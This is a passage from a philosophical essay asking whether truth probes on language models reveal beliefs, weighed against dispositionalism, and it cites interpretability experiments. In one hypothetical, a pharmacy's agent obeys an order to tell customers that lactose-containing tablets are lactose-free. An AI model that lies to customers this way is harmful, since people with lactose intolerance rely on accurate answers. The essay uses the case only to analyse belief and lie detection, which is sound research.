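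Truth probes would supply only a small part of such a log. Researchers have to choose the statements to test in advance, and a truth probe doesn't reveal goals. Chalmers also expects a network to encode momentary judgments in its activity but standing beliefs in its weights. A truth probe reads activity while the model is processing a statement, so at best it detects a judgment. If a trained model has beliefs, it presumably still has them when it isn't running and there is no activity to read.

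### The argument from inner truth

Someone who thinks that probes can reveal what models really believe might argue against dispositionalism like this:

1. Language models encode whether statements are true.
2. What a model encodes sometimes departs from what it says.
3. In those cases, the model believes what it encodes.
4. So what a model believes does not depend on its dispositions.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because saying something is only one way of showing a belief. Ryle's skater, for example, showed his doubts by keeping to the edge of the pond. The argument needs a stronger second premise, that the encoding sometimes departs from the model's *whole pattern* of dispositions, including how it reasons, plans and acts.

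Suppose a pharmacy uses a language agent to answer questions and make up orders, and a certain brand of tablet contains lactose. An agent with the full outward pattern says so, corrects people who deny it, and leaves the tablets out of orders for customers who can't digest lactose. There are four possible cases:

| | Outward pattern present | Outward pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoding present** | Both sides say the agent believes it | Only the argument's defender says so |
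| **Encoding absent** | Only the dispositionalist says so | Neither side says so |

When a model has both the encoding and the pattern, the first premise is true, but the two agree, so the case can't decide between the theories. Capable models are probably in this position on many ordinary facts, since Smolin and Wilder found that such models' words and choices tend to agree.

The argument depends on a case in which a model encodes a proposition but lacks the outward pattern of believing it, and experiments have not produced a clear example. Suppose the pharmacy orders the agent to tell customers that the tablets are lactose-free. The agent obeys, but still leaves the tablets out of orders for customers who avoid lactose. It is lying, and both sides can say that it believes the tablets contain lactose, because most of the outward pattern remains. Cooney's trained models are similar, since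 their reasoning and their conduct on new tasks revealed their hidden beliefs. Minerva also usually rejected a falsehood when the prompt asked for the truth, so it was disposed to answer correctly in at least some ordinary conditions.

The third premise would be hard to accept if the agent also packed the tablets for people who can't digest lactose and treated the tablets as lactose-free in every conversation. It would be more natural to say that the agent contained information it failed to use. Similarly, a customer's gut can react to the lactose in a tablet while the customer believes there is none.

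**Encoding absent, pattern present.** If this happens, the first premise is false of the proposition in question. The absence of an encoding is hard to establish, because a probe that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong layer, or the model may encode truth in a form that the probe's simple set of weights can't read. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way, and say that it would then have beliefs in *some* sense but no single belief-like representation. A dispositionalist would accept that description.

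When a model neither encodes a proposition nor shows the pattern of dispositions associated with believing it, nobody thinks the model has the belief. A probe will still produce a number, such as a probability that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Researchers who want to establish the first premise therefore need to check that their probe's outputs are suitably uncertain for statements on which the model could have no opinion.

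### How a dispositionalist can reply

A dispositionalist can accept that models encode truth and say that the encoding is the basis of a belief, as molecular structure is the basis of a glass's fragility. A truth direction might then explain why the pharmacy's agent both warns customers about lactose and packs their orders correctly, but it would not be the agent's belief.

She can add that the encoding matters to belief because of what it disposes the model to do. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that strengthening an answer's internal trace usually moved a model's output towards that answer. They also gave Gemma 3 27B examples of their measurements of such traces, sorted into low, medium and high. Without explaining the labels, they asked it to predict the measurement for new questions. It was right 39% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When they inserted the trace of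 a false answer without changing the text, the model's predictions of "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47% on factual questions. The trace therefore affected what the model reported as well as what it answered, which makes it a more plausible basis for a belief.

These experiments don't settle whether the trace is the belief itself or only its basis, because both sides expect a believer's inner states to have such effects.

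The dispositionalist's remaining reply is that an encoding that affects nothing is not a belief, which Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition also implies. But she has to be careful about what counts as an effect. Almost any internal activity would change a model's output if an experimenter amplified it enough, so if she counts dispositions to respond to such interventions, her reply rules out almost no encodings. She should count what the model would do in response to prompts, evidence and the results of its own actions, and use interventions only to find out what explains those responses.

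### Findings that would favour each side

The strongest evidence for the inner view would be a single encoding that met all four conditions across topics, conversations and model families. Altering it would have to change what a model asserts, infers, plans and does with its tools in matching ways. "Belief" might then come to name that encoding, as "gold" names a particular metal. A dispositionalist could still call the encoding a basis for belief rather than belief itself, but would find that distinction harder to justify.

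The opposite finding would be a model that speaks and acts consistently on a subject although its encodings of truth vary from task to task and none of them alone controls its behaviour. If we could still predict that behaviour by attributing beliefs to the model, we would have good reason to think that belief does not require a uniform inner mark of truth. The results so far slightly favour this possibility, since the general truth direction in Ying and colleagues' experiment was easy to read but did not improve the model's answers. To establish it, researchers would need to measure outward consistency and inner encoding in the same capable model, with probes reliable enough that failing to find an encoding would be evidence that there isn't one.

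Researchers could also study cases where a probe and the agent's words disagree. Suppose the pharmacy's agent says that the tablets are lactose-free, but a probe indicates that it encodes that they contain lactose. The researchers could give it a hundred orders to fill in separate conversations, some of them for customers who can't digest lactose. If it left the tablets out of those customers' orders, we would trust the probe over the agent's words. If it packed them every time, however the researchers changed the wording or incentives, we would probably decide that the probe was wrong. A representationalist can accept both conclusions by saying that behavior shows which inner state is the belief, but she would have little reason to call the state the probe detected a belief if it conflicted with everything the agent did.
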